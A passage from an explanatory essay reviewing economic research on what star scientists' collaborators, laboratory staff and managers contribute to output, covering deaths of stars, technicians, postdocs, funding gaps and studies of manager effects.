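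| Total | +5.2% (not significant) |

Collaborators wrote only about 11% of the articles before the death. In a field that would otherwise have produced 100 articles, their contribution falls from 11 to about 9, while everyone else's rises from 89 to about 97. The total is about 105, which agrees with the 5.2% in the table. The real difference in how the two groups' output changed could be larger, because the team could identify only authors at American medical schools or with NIH funding. They had to count the star's other coauthors, such as those abroad, as non-collaborators.

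The fall among collaborators is much larger than the 8.2% fall in coauthors' total output in *Superstar Extinction*. The samples and measures differ, but the gap suggests that some collaborators moved to other topics instead of simply publishing less.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the field before, not from the star's established rivals. The newcomers worked on the field's central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere and drew on more recent research. The number of articles that cited nothing else in the field rose by about 14%, while the number that cited earlier work in the field did not grow. The newcomers' articles did not usually overturn what the field believed, and Azoulay and colleagues compare them to many small revolutions.

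In a longer working-paper version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) also found that scientists who later became stars themselves were especially likely to contribute to a field after its star had died.

#### What had kept newcomers out

Few of the stars could have used an official position to reject rivals' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a dominant figure was enough to discourage outsiders.

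Their main evidence is that more newcomers entered a field when the star who died was more eminent. Articles by non-collaborators rose by 13% in the fields of the more highly cited half of stars, and by a statistically insignificant 4% in the fields of the other half. When the team divided the stars by funding instead, the increases were 18% for the better-funded stars and 1% for the rest. Intimidation could explain these differences, but so could money, since a well-funded star's death may leave more funding for others to apply for.

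The star's collaborators may also keep outsiders away. In the fields of the more highly cited stars, growth was weaker if several collaborators had recently served on review panels, published editorials or held much of the field's funding. It was also weaker in close-knit fields, where people shared methods and often wrote papers together. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, and the team treats them as correlations because powerful collaborators are not spread across fields at random.

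The working paper concludes that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". This is supported by the fact that the fields that grew most after a star's death had been losing momentum in the star's last years. However, most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The effect was small and imprecisely estimated in the fields of older stars, even though one would expect older stars to be the ones who had stayed too long.

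#### The net effect on science

The newcomers published more in the dead star's field and less in others, and their total publications and grants did not increase. Their additional papers made up for the collaborators' decline within the field, but did not replace the coauthors' lost output in science as a whole, because the newcomers had shifted their work from other fields. Measured by the number of papers, a good part of what a star gives coauthors therefore seems to be a gain to science, though small increases spread over thousands of other scientists would be hard to detect.

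The comparison could look different if it accounted for the value of the work. The newcomers' articles were unusually influential, but nobody knows how influential their articles in other fields would have been had they written those instead. Azoulay and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about the total effect. They think stars probably benefit science over a whole career, and note that a dominant figure may help a young field by getting its members to share assumptions and methods.

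### Young physicists who work with stars

If newcomers bring fresh ideas to a star's field, people who start their careers close to a star might become less original. *Don't follow the leader* (2023) tests this by comparing the content of more than 250,000 abstracts from American Physical Society journals to measure novelty and innovation. Its stars are a far smaller group, the top 0.1% of physicists by h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

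Physicists who collaborated with stars or often cited them published more, received more citations and wrote on more varied subjects than other physicists. Those who frequently worked with a star early in their careers also went on to build impressive records. But their publication rates, citations and innovation were significantly lower when the researchers excluded the collaboration with the star.

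This suggests that some of the junior physicist's early advantage lasts only as long as the partnership. The evidence is weaker than that from the studies of star scientists' deaths, because stars and junior physicists choose each other. Junior physicists who spend several years on a star's projects also have less time for their own, so a thinner independent record does not necessarily mean that the star made them less original.

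### Promoting a star's work

Scientists can also help a star by drawing attention to the star's papers. The effect of this promotion is difficult to measure while the star is alive, because good papers attract both promotion and citations. After the star dies, the existing papers stay the same, but other people may promote them more.

*Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force* (Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) compared 27,147 papers by 720 elite life scientists who died between 1969 and 2003 with papers by living scientists of similar career age. The comparison papers had appeared at the same time and attracted similar numbers of citations. After a star's death, citations to the star's papers rose by 7.4% relative to the comparison papers. They should have fallen if the star's own salesmanship had mattered most.

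The increase in citations was very uneven across each scientist's papers. Citations rose by 91% for the least-cited tenth, though from a very low level, and by more than 17% for the most-cited tenth. Citations did not rise for papers in the middle.

To see whether promotion was responsible, the team searched journals for obituaries, interviews, retrospectives and other articles celebrating a particular scientist. About 49% of the dead scientists had at least one such article published between the year before their death and four years after it, compared with 6% of the living scientists over an equivalent period. The writers were typically former coauthors, former trainees, people at the same institution or specialists in the same subject, but the extra citations came from a much wider group.

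The team then used only information from before the death to predict how many citations each paper would receive, and compared the prediction with the actual number. Papers by dead scientists did about 11% better than those by living ones. Tributes to the scientist statistically accounted for about 41% of this advantage. The share was still 37% when the team excluded citations from the first five years and citations by the scientist's coauthors and the tribute writers. Azoulay and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because scientists who receive more tributes may differ in other ways that also attract citations.

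Unlike most research on stars, this study examines what other people do for the star. It suggests that a star's measured impact depends partly on associates' work, and that this work makes the most difference to papers few people have noticed. Promoting those papers helps science if they are good, but if they are no better than neglected papers by living scientists, it mainly diverts readers' limited attention from other scientists to the star. The study cannot distinguish between these cases.

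The 7.4% is also a poor guide to what an employee could achieve by promoting a living researcher. Readers may discount praise from a researcher's own employee that they would accept in an obituary.

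## Technicians, staff scientists and students in the laboratory

The technicians, students and other researchers in a star's laboratory help to produce the star's research, while colleagues who promote the papers do so after the research is finished. Economists study the laboratory members' work through staff lists, payrolls and surveys.

### Who works in a laboratory and what they do

*Adaptating Organization in Science* (Shibayama, Baba and Walsh, 2013) uses a 2010 questionnaire sent to 900 professors who ran biology laboratories at Japanese universities, of whom 396 replied. Their laboratories had on average 1.6 senior staff (full or associate professors), 2.6 junior researchers (junior faculty and postdocs), 2.8 doctoral students and 1.1 technicians. Postdocs have a doctorate and usually hold a temporary research post.

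The survey divided research into planning, experiments and writing papers, and recorded whether each rank led, supported or took no part in each. Heads mostly led the planning and junior members mostly led the experiments, but only 35% of laboratories kept strictly to this conventional pattern. Junior members took a leading part in planning in about a third of laboratories, and heads took a leading part in experiments in about half.

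Shibayama and colleagues' survey scored each person's part in a research task from 0 (none) to 2 (leading). These questions left out technicians, who usually work only on experiments, but the results still bear on a common argument for hiring support staff, that it frees the laboratory head from bench work. Each additional point for the head's part in experiments was associated with about 32% fewer citations per researcher in laboratories doing applied research, but about 59% more in laboratories doing purely basic research.

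The professors interviewed for the study suggested why it might help for a lab head to do bench work. A head who works beside the members spots their mistakes early and keeps up with new techniques. One professor said that heads who have stopped doing experiments sometimes misread results and give foolish instructions, which members then follow. In applied research, where plans change less often, the head's time may be better spent elsewhere. A technician who takes over a head's experiments could therefore help some heads but cut others off from a source of ideas.

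Laboratories also did better when junior members took a larger part in planning. Each additional point for participation was associated with about 52% more citations per researcher in basic research and 43% more in applied research, though the applied result was significant only at the 10% level. The association was not significant at lower-ranked universities. Members may work harder on projects they helped to choose, but heads probably also delegate more to able people. Shibayama and colleagues, who surveyed each laboratory only once, accept that differences in ability could explain part of the association.

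### One more postdoc, student or technician

The most direct estimates of what each type of laboratory member adds come from the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose laboratories are a good proxy for those of star scientists. Conti and Liu (2015), in *Bringing the lab back in*, obtained complete staff lists for 1966 to 2000, covering 119 PIs and 5,694 laboratory members. They related the number of each type of member in a laboratory to how many papers it published that year, and separately to its chance of publishing in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, which they call a breakthrough.

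According to a summary by Schaller (2021) in *The costs and benefits of a modified biomedical science workforce*, an additional postdoc was associated with 0.34 more papers a year and an additional doctoral student with 0.14 more. An additional technician made no difference to the number of papers.

The pattern for breakthroughs was different. Doctoral students contributed as much as postdocs who had won their own fellowships, while postdocs without fellowships had no visible effect. Technicians made a clear contribution to breakthroughs, although they seemed to add nothing to total output.

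#### How technicians could add breakthroughs but not papers

Breakthrough papers are part of the total, so if technicians produce more of them and nothing else changes, the total must also rise. That rise may be too small to detect. If a technician added a hypothetical 0.05 breakthrough papers a year, the laboratory would gain one every 20 years. This could be a large proportional increase in breakthroughs but still be undetectable against the ordinary variation in the total.

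Technicians might also lead a laboratory to publish fewer but more ambitious papers, for instance by carrying out the extra experiments that a leading journal requires. However, Conti and Liu report that their results for overall output stayed the same when they weighted papers by journal impact factor, which should have revealed any substantial shift towards leading journals. Either the effect of technicians is small, or the estimates are too imprecise to show it.

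#### Whether technicians cause the breakthroughs

A PI with generous grants can afford technicians and better equipment, and can attract better students. Comparing each laboratory with itself in other years would remove lasting differences such as the PI's talent, but some confounding would remain. A PI who gets a striking result may hire a technician to follow it up, and the result may then appear in *Cell* mainly because it was striking.

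The figures for postdocs suggest that this kind of selection matters. Postdocs with and without fellowships do much the same job, yet only those with fellowships were associated with breakthroughs. Fellowships may give postdocs more freedom, but the committees that award them also pick strong candidates with promising projects, and strong candidates tend to choose strong laboratories. Strong technicians may do the same.

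However, money and talent should also raise the number of ordinary papers, and technicians were not associated with more of those. If selection explains the result, it must favour breakthroughs in particular, for example because some PIs prefer a few ambitious projects that need a lot of technical work. Technicians could also plausibly have a real effect. Liu suggested to Fisher Scientific's *Who to Hire?* that doctoral students may be better placed than others to work on long, risky projects. The same could be true of technicians, who do not need a steady supply of papers to get their next job.

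The MIT figures are a good reason not to judge technicians by the number of papers a laboratory publishes, but they are much weaker evidence that hiring a technician would produce a breakthrough. A convincing test of that would need a natural experiment in which technicians arrive or leave.

### How new students changed their advisers' output

A political decision in China provided such a test for doctoral students. Almost no Chinese students went to Western doctoral programmes during the Cultural Revolution. After Deng Xiaoping's reforms of December 1978, the government encouraged its best students to study abroad. American universities awarded 65 mathematics doctorates to people with Chinese surnames in 1980 and 381 in 1990.

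The new students were much more likely than others to choose an adviser of Chinese heritage. Borjas, Doran and Shen (2017), in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*, used this tendency to measure how students affect their advisers. Their data cover 1975 to 2004 and include 219 advisers with Chinese surnames and 5,277 others, all of whom had published before 1986. Doctorates took a median of six years and publication took longer, so they treated 1989 as the first year in which the students could clearly affect their advisers' papers.

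The model is a difference-in-differences comparison of three groups:

papersᵢₜ = *g* × (Chinese heritageᵢ × Afterₜ) + *h* × (Exposedᵢ × Afterₜ) + adviser + year + experience + error

After equals 1 from 1989 onwards. Exposed equals 1 for advisers without Chinese heritage in departments that attracted many of the new students. The team identified these as departments where advisers of Chinese heritage had supervised at least three dissertations between 1981 and 1985. Advisers in the remaining departments are the baseline. The other terms are adjustments like those in Waldinger's equation for the German departments.

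#### Who gained and who lost

The estimate of *g* was 0.167 papers a year, so advisers of Chinese heritage published about 1.7 more papers per decade than they otherwise would have, roughly 11% above their earlier average of 1.5 papers a year. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.34. Exposed advisers lost more than half a paper per decade. Citations per paper did not change measurably for either group.

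Advisers of Chinese heritage gained hardly any additional students. Each year they supervised 0.077 more Chinese students and 0.050 fewer others, a net increase of about one student every 40 years. Most of their gain must therefore have come from having different students. A shared language and background probably helped, since a Chinese adviser and a Chinese student wrote about one more joint paper than other pairs. Greater talent among the Chinese students is a less likely explanation, because their later careers were much like those of their classmates.

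Borjas and colleagues also see signs that the students improved work their advisers did without them, but their figures give this only limited support. After adjusting for experience, advisers of Chinese heritage published almost 0.3 more papers a year after 1989 than before, compared with 0.2 more for the baseline group. Papers written with Chinese mathematicians, including students, rose by about 0.15 a year in the first group and 0.04 in the second. This difference of 0.11 is about as large as the first group's total gain relative to the baseline, so most of the benefit may have come from joint papers.

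#### Why the gains and losses cancelled out

The number of doctoral places in mathematics stayed roughly constant, so the new students displaced American ones. Exposed advisers had fewer students to work with, and their departments may have given them more administrative work. By a rough calculation, the 219 advisers who gained published about 37 more papers a year in total (219 × 0.167). About 15% of the other 5,277 advisers, some 810 people, were in exposed departments. If each published 0.05 fewer papers a year, together they published about 40 fewer.

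In a 2015 draft, Borjas and colleagues describe the losses as almost exactly offsetting the gains, so some established advisers benefited, but as a group they gained almost nothing. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Ethnic Complementarities in Academic Collaborations* (2015), adds that universities could have avoided the losses by admitting more doctoral students.

This is rare evidence on what junior people do for senior ones, but it comes from a field without laboratories. Borjas and colleagues note that chemistry professors depend much more on large teams of students, who do most of the research. Gaining or losing good students could well have a larger effect in chemistry.

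### What staff scientists cost

Students and postdocs leave just as they become most useful. Some reformers have therefore urged American laboratories to employ more staff scientists, who have finished their postdoctoral training and do research as permanent or long-term employees. Principal investigators often object that staff scientists are too expensive.

Schaller compared the cost of each position with the number of papers its holders publish, using data on people who had won individual NIH awards. The first two columns of figures in the table are Schaller's, and the last two show the cost divided by the number of papers.

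| Position | Yearly cost | Papers per year | Cost per paper | Cost per first-author paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student, without tuition | $33,639 | 1.37 | $24,600 | $38,200 |
| Doctoral student, with tuition | $52,055 | 1.37 | $38,000 | $59,200 |
| Postdoc | $64,194 | 1.57 | $40,900 | $72,100 |
| Staff scientist | $102,034 | 3.02 | $33,800 | $114,600 |

A staff scientist costs less per paper than a postdoc when all papers are counted. Whether a staff scientist also costs less than a student depends on who pays the tuition, which a PI can often ignore because the university covers it. The staff scientist is by far the most expensive choice when only first-author papers are counted, but these are a poor measure of a supporting role, since a staff scientist's job may be to help other people finish their papers.

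#### The assumptions behind the comparison

The figure of 3.02 papers comes from holders of an award for postdocs who are about to start their own laboratories, whom Schaller used in place of staff scientists. The NIH had made only 84 awards to staff scientists by late 2019, too recently for much of the work to have appeared. The two groups had published similar numbers of papers in the early data. But future laboratory heads are unusually ambitious, and some already publish as the senior author, which a staff scientist in another person's laboratory would do less often. Schaller did replace the award holders' count of first-author papers with the lower figure for postdocs, because the early data showed that staff scientists wrote fewer first-author papers.

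A more basic difficulty is that every coauthor gets full credit for a paper that might have appeared without them. This may largely explain why postdocs in Schaller's data publish 1.57 papers a year, while one additional postdoc at MIT was associated with only 0.34 more papers for the laboratory.

The ranking of students and postdocs reverses under the MIT estimates. At Schaller's prices, an additional paper costs about $189,000 through hiring postdocs ($64,194 / 0.34) and $240,000 through hiring students ($33,639 / 0.14), even before adding tuition. These figures combine recent salaries with output from 1966 to 2000, so they are useful only for comparing the two positions.

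There is no such estimate for staff scientists. Schaller reports that Conti and Liu expected them to add little to a laboratory's total output, as technicians did, and objects that staff scientists have very different skills. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show how much staff scientists add. Based on cost alone, a staff scientist is worth hiring instead of a postdoc if they add at least 1.6 times as much to the laboratory's output, and instead of students if they add at least 3 times as much as one student.

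A longer stay could help a staff scientist reach that level. Doctoral students publish little at first and are most productive around the time they graduate, whereas an experienced staff scientist can work at a steady rate for years. If scientists resemble the inventors whose partnerships became more valuable over successive projects, a laboratory also loses some of that accumulated value each time a trainee leaves. Yearly paper counts during a short award don't capture that loss.

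### Staff share a PI's bad luck

Many laboratory members are paid from their PI's grants. In the United States, the NIH's main research grant usually lasts four or five years, after which the PI has to apply for renewal. Even when the application succeeds, the money sometimes arrives late, because Congress has not passed a budget or because the PI had to revise the application. About a fifth of the renewed grants that expired between 2005 and 2018 had a funding gap of at least 30 days.

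*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university payrolls to tax records to track what happened to people paid by NIH grants. It compared laboratories whose grants were renewed late with those whose grants were renewed on time. All of the grants were eventually renewed, so the NIH had judged the projects in both groups worth more funding.

The table shows how much a delay raised the share of people with no earnings in the United States, averaged over the following five years.

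| Group | Increase in percentage points | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with one main grant: everyone | 3.0 | At the 1% level |
| Doctoral students and postdocs | 6.1 | At the 1% level |
| Other staff, including undergraduates | 2.6 | At the 10% level |
| Faculty | 0.3 | No |
| Laboratories with several main grants: everyone | −0.9 | No |

The 3-point increase for everyone is large compared with normal turnover. In single-grant laboratories without a delay, the share of people with no US earnings rose by about 8 points between the year before the grant expired and five years after. About half of the additional people without US earnings seem to have left the country, and most published much less afterwards. Among those who kept working in the United States, a delay lowered earnings by 20%, with the largest falls among trainees and other non-faculty staff.

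The estimates for particular groups are less certain. The difference between trainees and other staff could be due to chance, and the range for faculty extends to an increase of about 3 points. The "other staff" group combines technicians with research scientists and undergraduates, so there is no separate figure for technicians.

Interviews with six PIs suggest how the losses happen. Pay is a laboratory's largest expense, so it is hard to protect when money runs short. One PI lost a technician who was unsure of the funding and found another job before the grant came through. Another expected to first let go of support staff who were not involved in publications. People who are not named on papers may therefore be the most exposed when a grant is late. Someone choosing a job in a laboratory has good reason to ask how many grants it has.

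#### Delays as a test of what staff contribute

Funding delays also approximate the experiment missing from the MIT data, because they force laboratories to cut staff for reasons partly outside the PI's control. In *Science, Interrupted*, Tham (2020) found that single-grant laboratories with a delay spent 26% less in an average month over the two years around the grant's expiry, and 94% less at the lowest point. Most of the fall was in payments to employees. Spending caught up with that of other laboratories about nine months after the grant expired.

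Tham then looked for an effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell whether output fell. Even precise estimates would not have isolated the contribution of technicians, because the delays also reduced spending on supplies and other researchers.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how much one excellent technician or laboratory manager adds to a star's output. The payroll records used in the research on funding delays show whom each grant paid every month and in what occupation. Economists could use them to find technicians who died or left suddenly for personal reasons, then compare their laboratories with similar ones whose technicians stayed.

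Researchers would need data on many laboratories that lost a technician to measure the effect on output. Suppose a laboratory publishes an average of five papers a year, with Poisson variation, and losing its technician reduces its output by 10%, or half a paper a year. Between the five years before the loss and the five years after, the yearly average would typically change by about 1.4 papers through chance alone, nearly three times the effect. With 64 laboratories that lost a technician and 64 that did not, the standard error would be about 0.25 papers, just small enough to detect a loss of half a paper. Real output varies more than this, so more laboratories would be needed.

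That study would measure how much the average technician adds. To measure how much an excellent one adds, economists would also need a measure of quality that does not depend on the laboratory's success, such as ratings from earlier employers. Otherwise they would tend to count technicians as excellent because they had worked for a star.

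## How much managers change the output of their teams

Economists have measured how much individual managers add to their teams' output, though nobody has yet measured what one excellent technician adds to a laboratory. Large organisations often move managers between teams, or workers between managers, and these moves show how much a team's output depends on its manager. Most of the evidence comes from routine work rather than research.

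### Isolating a manager's effect

A team's output reflects its members, equipment and location as well as its manager. To separate these, economists look for the part of the output that moves with the manager. Suppose, as an invented example, that two offices swap managers:

| Claims processed per week | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| North office | 110 (under Ana) | 100 (under Ben) |
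| South office | 80 (under Ben) | 88 (under Ana) |

Before Ana and Ben swapped offices, Ana's office, North, processed 37.5% more claims than Ben's office, South. Only a 10% difference is due to Ana, because each office processes 10% more claims under her than under Ben. North also processes 25% more than South under either manager.

A regression does the same for hundreds of managers at once. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, used this form for government offices:

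ln *P*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + θₘ + τₜ + *u*ᵢₜ

Here *P*ᵢₜ is the output per worker of office *i* in quarter *t*, αᵢ is the effect of the office's lasting characteristics, and θₘ is the effect of *m*, the manager in charge at the time. The term τₜ adjusts for the quarter, and *u*ᵢₜ is the remainder. The comparison works only among offices linked by managers' moves, directly or through other offices. If no moves linked North and South, there would be no way to tell a good manager in North from a good office.

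Studies usually report the effect of a manager who is one standard deviation above average, or better than about 84% of managers. This compares managers with each other, not with having no manager. This comparison is useful for career decisions, because a candidate's marginal contribution depends on who would otherwise manage the team.

The method's weak point is that organisations rarely assign managers at random. This is not a problem if the best managers always go to the best offices, because αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between offices. But if headquarters sends a trusted manager to an office after an unusually bad quarter, the office would probably have recovered under anyone, and the method wrongly attributes the recovery to the manager. Managers may also go where their particular skills fit best, which makes their success a weaker guide to how they would do elsewhere.

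Researchers check whether output was already changing before a new manager arrived. They also check whether replacing a good manager with a bad one lowers output by about as much as the reverse raises it. If managers always moved to teams that suited them better, output would tend to rise after either change. Even identical managers would seem to differ by chance if each had led only a few teams, so careful researchers correct the estimated differences for noise.

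### Supervisors at a service company

In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015) measured the effects of front-line supervisors at a large service company. The details here come from their 2014 working paper, which covers 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses from June 2006 to May 2010. The company and the exact job are confidential, but the workers handled about 10.3 customer transactions an hour, and a computer timed each one. A boss led about nine workers at a time, and workers changed boss two or three times a year.

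Because the workers moved, the model describes each worker's output rather than the team's:

*q*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ / *N*ᵏ + experience + date + error

The term *a*ᵢ is the worker's own ability, *d*ⱼ is how much better or worse boss *j* is than the average boss, and *N* is the size of the team. The exponent *k* describes how a boss's help divides among the workers. If *k* is 0, the help is like a lecture, which benefits everyone equally no matter how many attend. If *k* is 1, it is like private tutoring, where time spent with one worker is time the others don't get. Lazear and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.3.

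A boss one standard deviation above average raised the team's output by 4.74 transactions an hour, or about 5%. Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised it by about 12 an hour, or 13%, more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine would. Bosses whose teams worked faster also tended to get better customer ratings, so the faster work did not reduce quality.

The effect on any one worker was modest. Divided among nine people, 4.74 transactions is about 0.5 each, while a worker one standard deviation above average in ability handled 1.33 more than the average worker. Much of a boss's value therefore came from influencing nine people at once. Someone who supports a single star influences only one person, though the star's output may be worth that of many people.

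The study's widely quoted estimate that the average boss is 1.75 times as productive as the average worker depends on an assumption, because the data show how bosses differ from each other but not what a team would produce without one. Lazear and colleagues assumed that a boss at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th, about 12 transactions an hour. That makes the average boss worth about 18, or 1.75 times the average worker's 10.3. They note that bosses at the company earned 1.5 to 2 times as much as workers, which is consistent with the estimate but doesn't test it.

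#### Whether assignment was close to random

New hires joined whichever teams had vacancies, which allowed a check on the results. The researchers estimated each boss's quality using only experienced workers, then used that estimate to predict the output of new hires in their first team. New hires produced 0.8 units more for each one-unit increase in their boss's estimated quality. Noise in the estimates alone would have lowered this figure from a perfect 1 to about 0.75, so the estimates predicted new hires' output about as well as they could have. This is strong evidence that the boss effects are real, at least in this company.

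#### Which workers gained and how long it lasted

Good bosses helped the better half of workers slightly more than the weaker half. Pairing the best bosses with the best workers, rather than the weakest, would have raised output by less than 1%. Supervisors therefore gained little from working with the most able people, at least in a job where the best workers are only somewhat faster than the rest. The rate at which workers left was also 12% lower under a boss one standard deviation above average than under an average one.

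The differences between bosses faded quickly once workers changed bosses. About 35% of a boss's distinctive effect remained after six months and 26% after a year. These bosses rarely assigned tasks or hired anyone, so teaching and motivation are the likely sources of their effect. Lazear and colleagues rightly avoid equating the lasting part with teaching and the fading part with motivation. If all bosses taught equally well, even lasting lessons would not show up as a difference between them. The company also kept introducing new products and processes, which could have made some lessons obsolete.

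### An experiment with random assignment

An experiment can remove the doubt about assignment. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) recruited 555 people, mostly students, at the University of Essex. Each manager led four different teams in turn, each made up of the manager and two workers whom the researchers assigned at random.

The teams had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and the lowest of the three scores counted as the team's result. The manager decided who worked on which kind of problem and could change this at any time. Only the manager could see the team's score, but it didn't show which kind of problem was holding it down, so the manager had to ask the workers. Workers received a fixed fee, so the manager could not motivate them with money.

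Everyone had taken individual tests of the same skills beforehand. The researchers used the scores to predict each team's result, then checked whether some managers' teams consistently did better than predicted. A manager one standard deviation above average raised the team's result by 0.22 standard deviations (p = 0.03). Without the adjustment for skill, the effect was 0.28, which includes the manager's own ability to solve problems. For comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in the two workers' combined skill improved the result by about 0.27.

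A 2024 abstract of Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues' *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* said that good managers have roughly twice the impact of good workers. The 2025 version makes the more modest comparison with the combined skill of both workers. Its estimate is less certain for the half of managers whom the researchers chose by lottery. One version of the model gives 0.18, which is not statistically significant, and another gives 0.25 (p = 0.05).

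#### People who volunteer to manage

Before the team sessions, all participants rated how much they wanted to be a manager. In 20 of the 39 sessions, the people who wanted the role most became managers, and in the other 19, managers were chosen by lottery. Teams whose managers had most wanted the role performed 0.13 standard deviations worse than teams with lottery-chosen managers (p = 0.09), or about 0.10 worse after adjusting for skills and other differences.

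The volunteers were more overconfident about their performance, and the ones who rated their own people skills highly tended to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Overconfidence may therefore explain why volunteers managed worse, but the evidence that they did is weak. Weidmann and colleagues assigned the selection rule to whole sessions, and each manager led four teams, yet they calculated the margin of error as if each team were separate evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The finding is better evidence that wanting to manage is not a sign of talent than that volunteers are worse managers.

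#### What predicts a good manager

Among managers chosen by lottery, two tests taken in advance predicted success. They measured fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (correlation 0.22), and economic decision-making, in a game about allocating limited resources well (0.23). Age, gender, work experience and personality did not clearly predict success. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the differences in managers' success. The game also resembles part of the managers' task in the experiment.

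Weidmann and colleagues then gave similar tests to store managers at a South American grocery chain. Economic decision-making again predicted performance, but fluid intelligence did not. For each standard deviation increase in the decision-making score, manager quality was 0.19 standard deviations higher.

They also estimated that a store manager one standard deviation above average raises sales by 25%. This figure is less trustworthy than the experiment because they used the same sales data to estimate each manager's effect and to measure what happened when a new manager arrived. They counted an arrival as an improvement if the new manager's estimated effect was higher than the average of the managers already there, so a manager who happened to arrive just as sales picked up would look like a good one. Fenizia dealt with this problem by rating managers without data from the quarters being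 compared.

#### What the good managers did

Good managers in the experiment noticed which kind of problem was holding the team back, kept workers motivated and matched people to the tasks they did best. Monitoring and motivation mattered more than matching. Managers one standard deviation above average made about half as many monitoring errors as the others. But these teams lasted about 15 minutes, so managers had little time to teach and could not move anyone to a different career.

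### Moving people to the right work

Over longer periods, deciding who does what seems to matter more. Fenizia's 2020 working paper covers 851 managers at 494 offices of the Italian social security agency between 2011 and 2017. The offices process claims for pensions, unemployment insurance and other benefits, and all follow the same rules. Managers had little power to hire or fire, and an anti-corruption law required those in the main offices to rotate every five years.

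A manager one standard deviation above average raised output per worker by 10%. Differences between managers accounted for about 9% of the variation in productivity, roughly a third as much as lasting differences between offices. There was little sign that the way managers were assigned to offices distorted these results. Output had not been changing before the better managers arrived, and offices gained about as much from getting a better manager as they lost from getting a worse one.

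Most of the gain came from having fewer workers rather than processing more claims. When an office got a manager whom Fenizia rated 10% better than the last, its workforce was 4.9% smaller after six quarters and its output was 1.7% higher, an increase hard to distinguish from zero. Older workers retired and the managers did not replace them. According to anecdotes from the agency, better managers gave prestigious and better-paid tasks to other employees, and senior staff who lost these tasks chose to leave. The quality of service did not fall.

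This saves a government agency money, which is different from increasing discoveries. A research manager whose group produced the same papers with fewer people would free money for other work without making the group's star more productive.

Minni (2024, *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*) studied 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers at a multinational company over ten years. Minni classed the fastest-promoted 30% of managers as good, and used the company's rotation of managers to compare their teams' outcomes. Workers who got a good manager were more likely to move to another job in the company, at the same level or higher. Their gains outlasted the manager's time at the firm, unlike most of the boss effects at the service company. A well-matched job can keep benefiting a worker after the manager who arranged it has gone.

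An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The value of good management, and also talent allocation* (2025) reports that workers' pay was 30% higher seven years after the change of manager, and estimates that doubling the share of good managers would increase output per worker by 61%. The 61% figure is hard to reconcile with the other studies. If 30% of managers are good, doubling the share means replacing another 30%, and each replacement would have to add about twice an average team's output to raise the total by 61%. Pay is also an imperfect measure of productivity, since a manager on the way up may be better placed to get subordinates promoted. The evidence that good managers move people into different jobs is more convincing than the estimate of what this is worth.

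### Producers and designers of video games

Mollick (2011), in *People and Process, Suits and Innovators*, studied PC game development, which is creative work and closer to research than handling claims or customer transactions. Teams of about 50 people spend months or years on a single game. The data cover 854 games made by 395 companies, with combined revenue of about $4 billion. Credits identify each game's producers, who manage the budget, schedule and team, and its designers, who invent the game and guide its development.

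Many of these people had worked in different combinations and at different companies, so Mollick could estimate how much of the variation in revenue was associated with each. The model adjusted for team size, year, genre, publisher, and whether the game was a sequel or used a licence such as a film title.

| Share of variation in revenue | All games in the sample | Only people who changed company |
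|---|---|---|
| Producers | 22.3% | 24.1% |
| Designers | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| Companies | 21.3% | 15.5% |

The other half of the variation went with none of the three. The designers' share was only marginally significant.

Shares of variation exaggerate the difference between producers and designers. Variation is measured in squared units, so the size of a typical effect is proportional to the square root of the share. For a game with one producer and one designer, a producer one standard deviation above average corresponds to revenue √0.223 = 0.47 standard deviations higher, and a similarly good designer to √0.074 = 0.27. The producer's share is three times the designer's, but the producer's effect is about 1.7 times as large.

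These figures are consistent with designers contributing as much as producers. Every game needs a design, but if everyone who gets to design a second game is about equally good, differences between designers will explain little of the revenue. For someone choosing a job, however, the differences are what count. If the results are right, a company's choice among the available producers mattered more than its choice among the available designers.

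Part of this could be selection, since companies may give their most promising games to their most trusted producers, whose records then look even better. Mollick replies that designers usually come up with the ideas, and that this largely determines the staffing. Mollick also notes that producers mattered just as much among people who had changed company, whom the new employer knew less well. This only partly rules out selection, because a new employer can look up the games a producer has worked on.

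Choosing projects may also be part of a manager's skill. *Why Middle Managers May Be the Most Important People in Your Company*, a Knowledge at Wharton article about Mollick's study, presents his results as evidence of managers' ability to select which ideas get resources. A laboratory head has this power, but an operations lead or project manager who works for one often does not.

Mollick's measure also gives little weight to the greatest successes. The average game earned $3.2 million and the most successful, *The Sims*, earned $260 million, so the model uses the logarithm of revenue, which counts a rise from $1 million to $10 million as much as a rise from $10 million to $100 million. The result describes who makes a typical game earn more. Different people could be behind the rare hits that earn much of the industry's money.

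### How far the results carry over to research

Papers are too infrequent to identify good managers the way transactions can. The service company's data cover about 2,950 worker-days per boss, each with many transactions. A research group publishes only a few papers a year, so a 10% change under a new manager would be as hard to distinguish from chance as the effect of losing a technician. A study of several hundred research managers might still show how much they differ overall, but neither the study nor the managers' employers could reliably identify the good ones by counting papers.

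Publication delays make attribution harder still. If papers appear two years after the work, those published in the first two years of a manager's three-year term reflect work done under the predecessor, but a simple regression would credit them to the new manager. Researchers could shift the dates, but the delay varies from project to project, and the most important results may take the longest.

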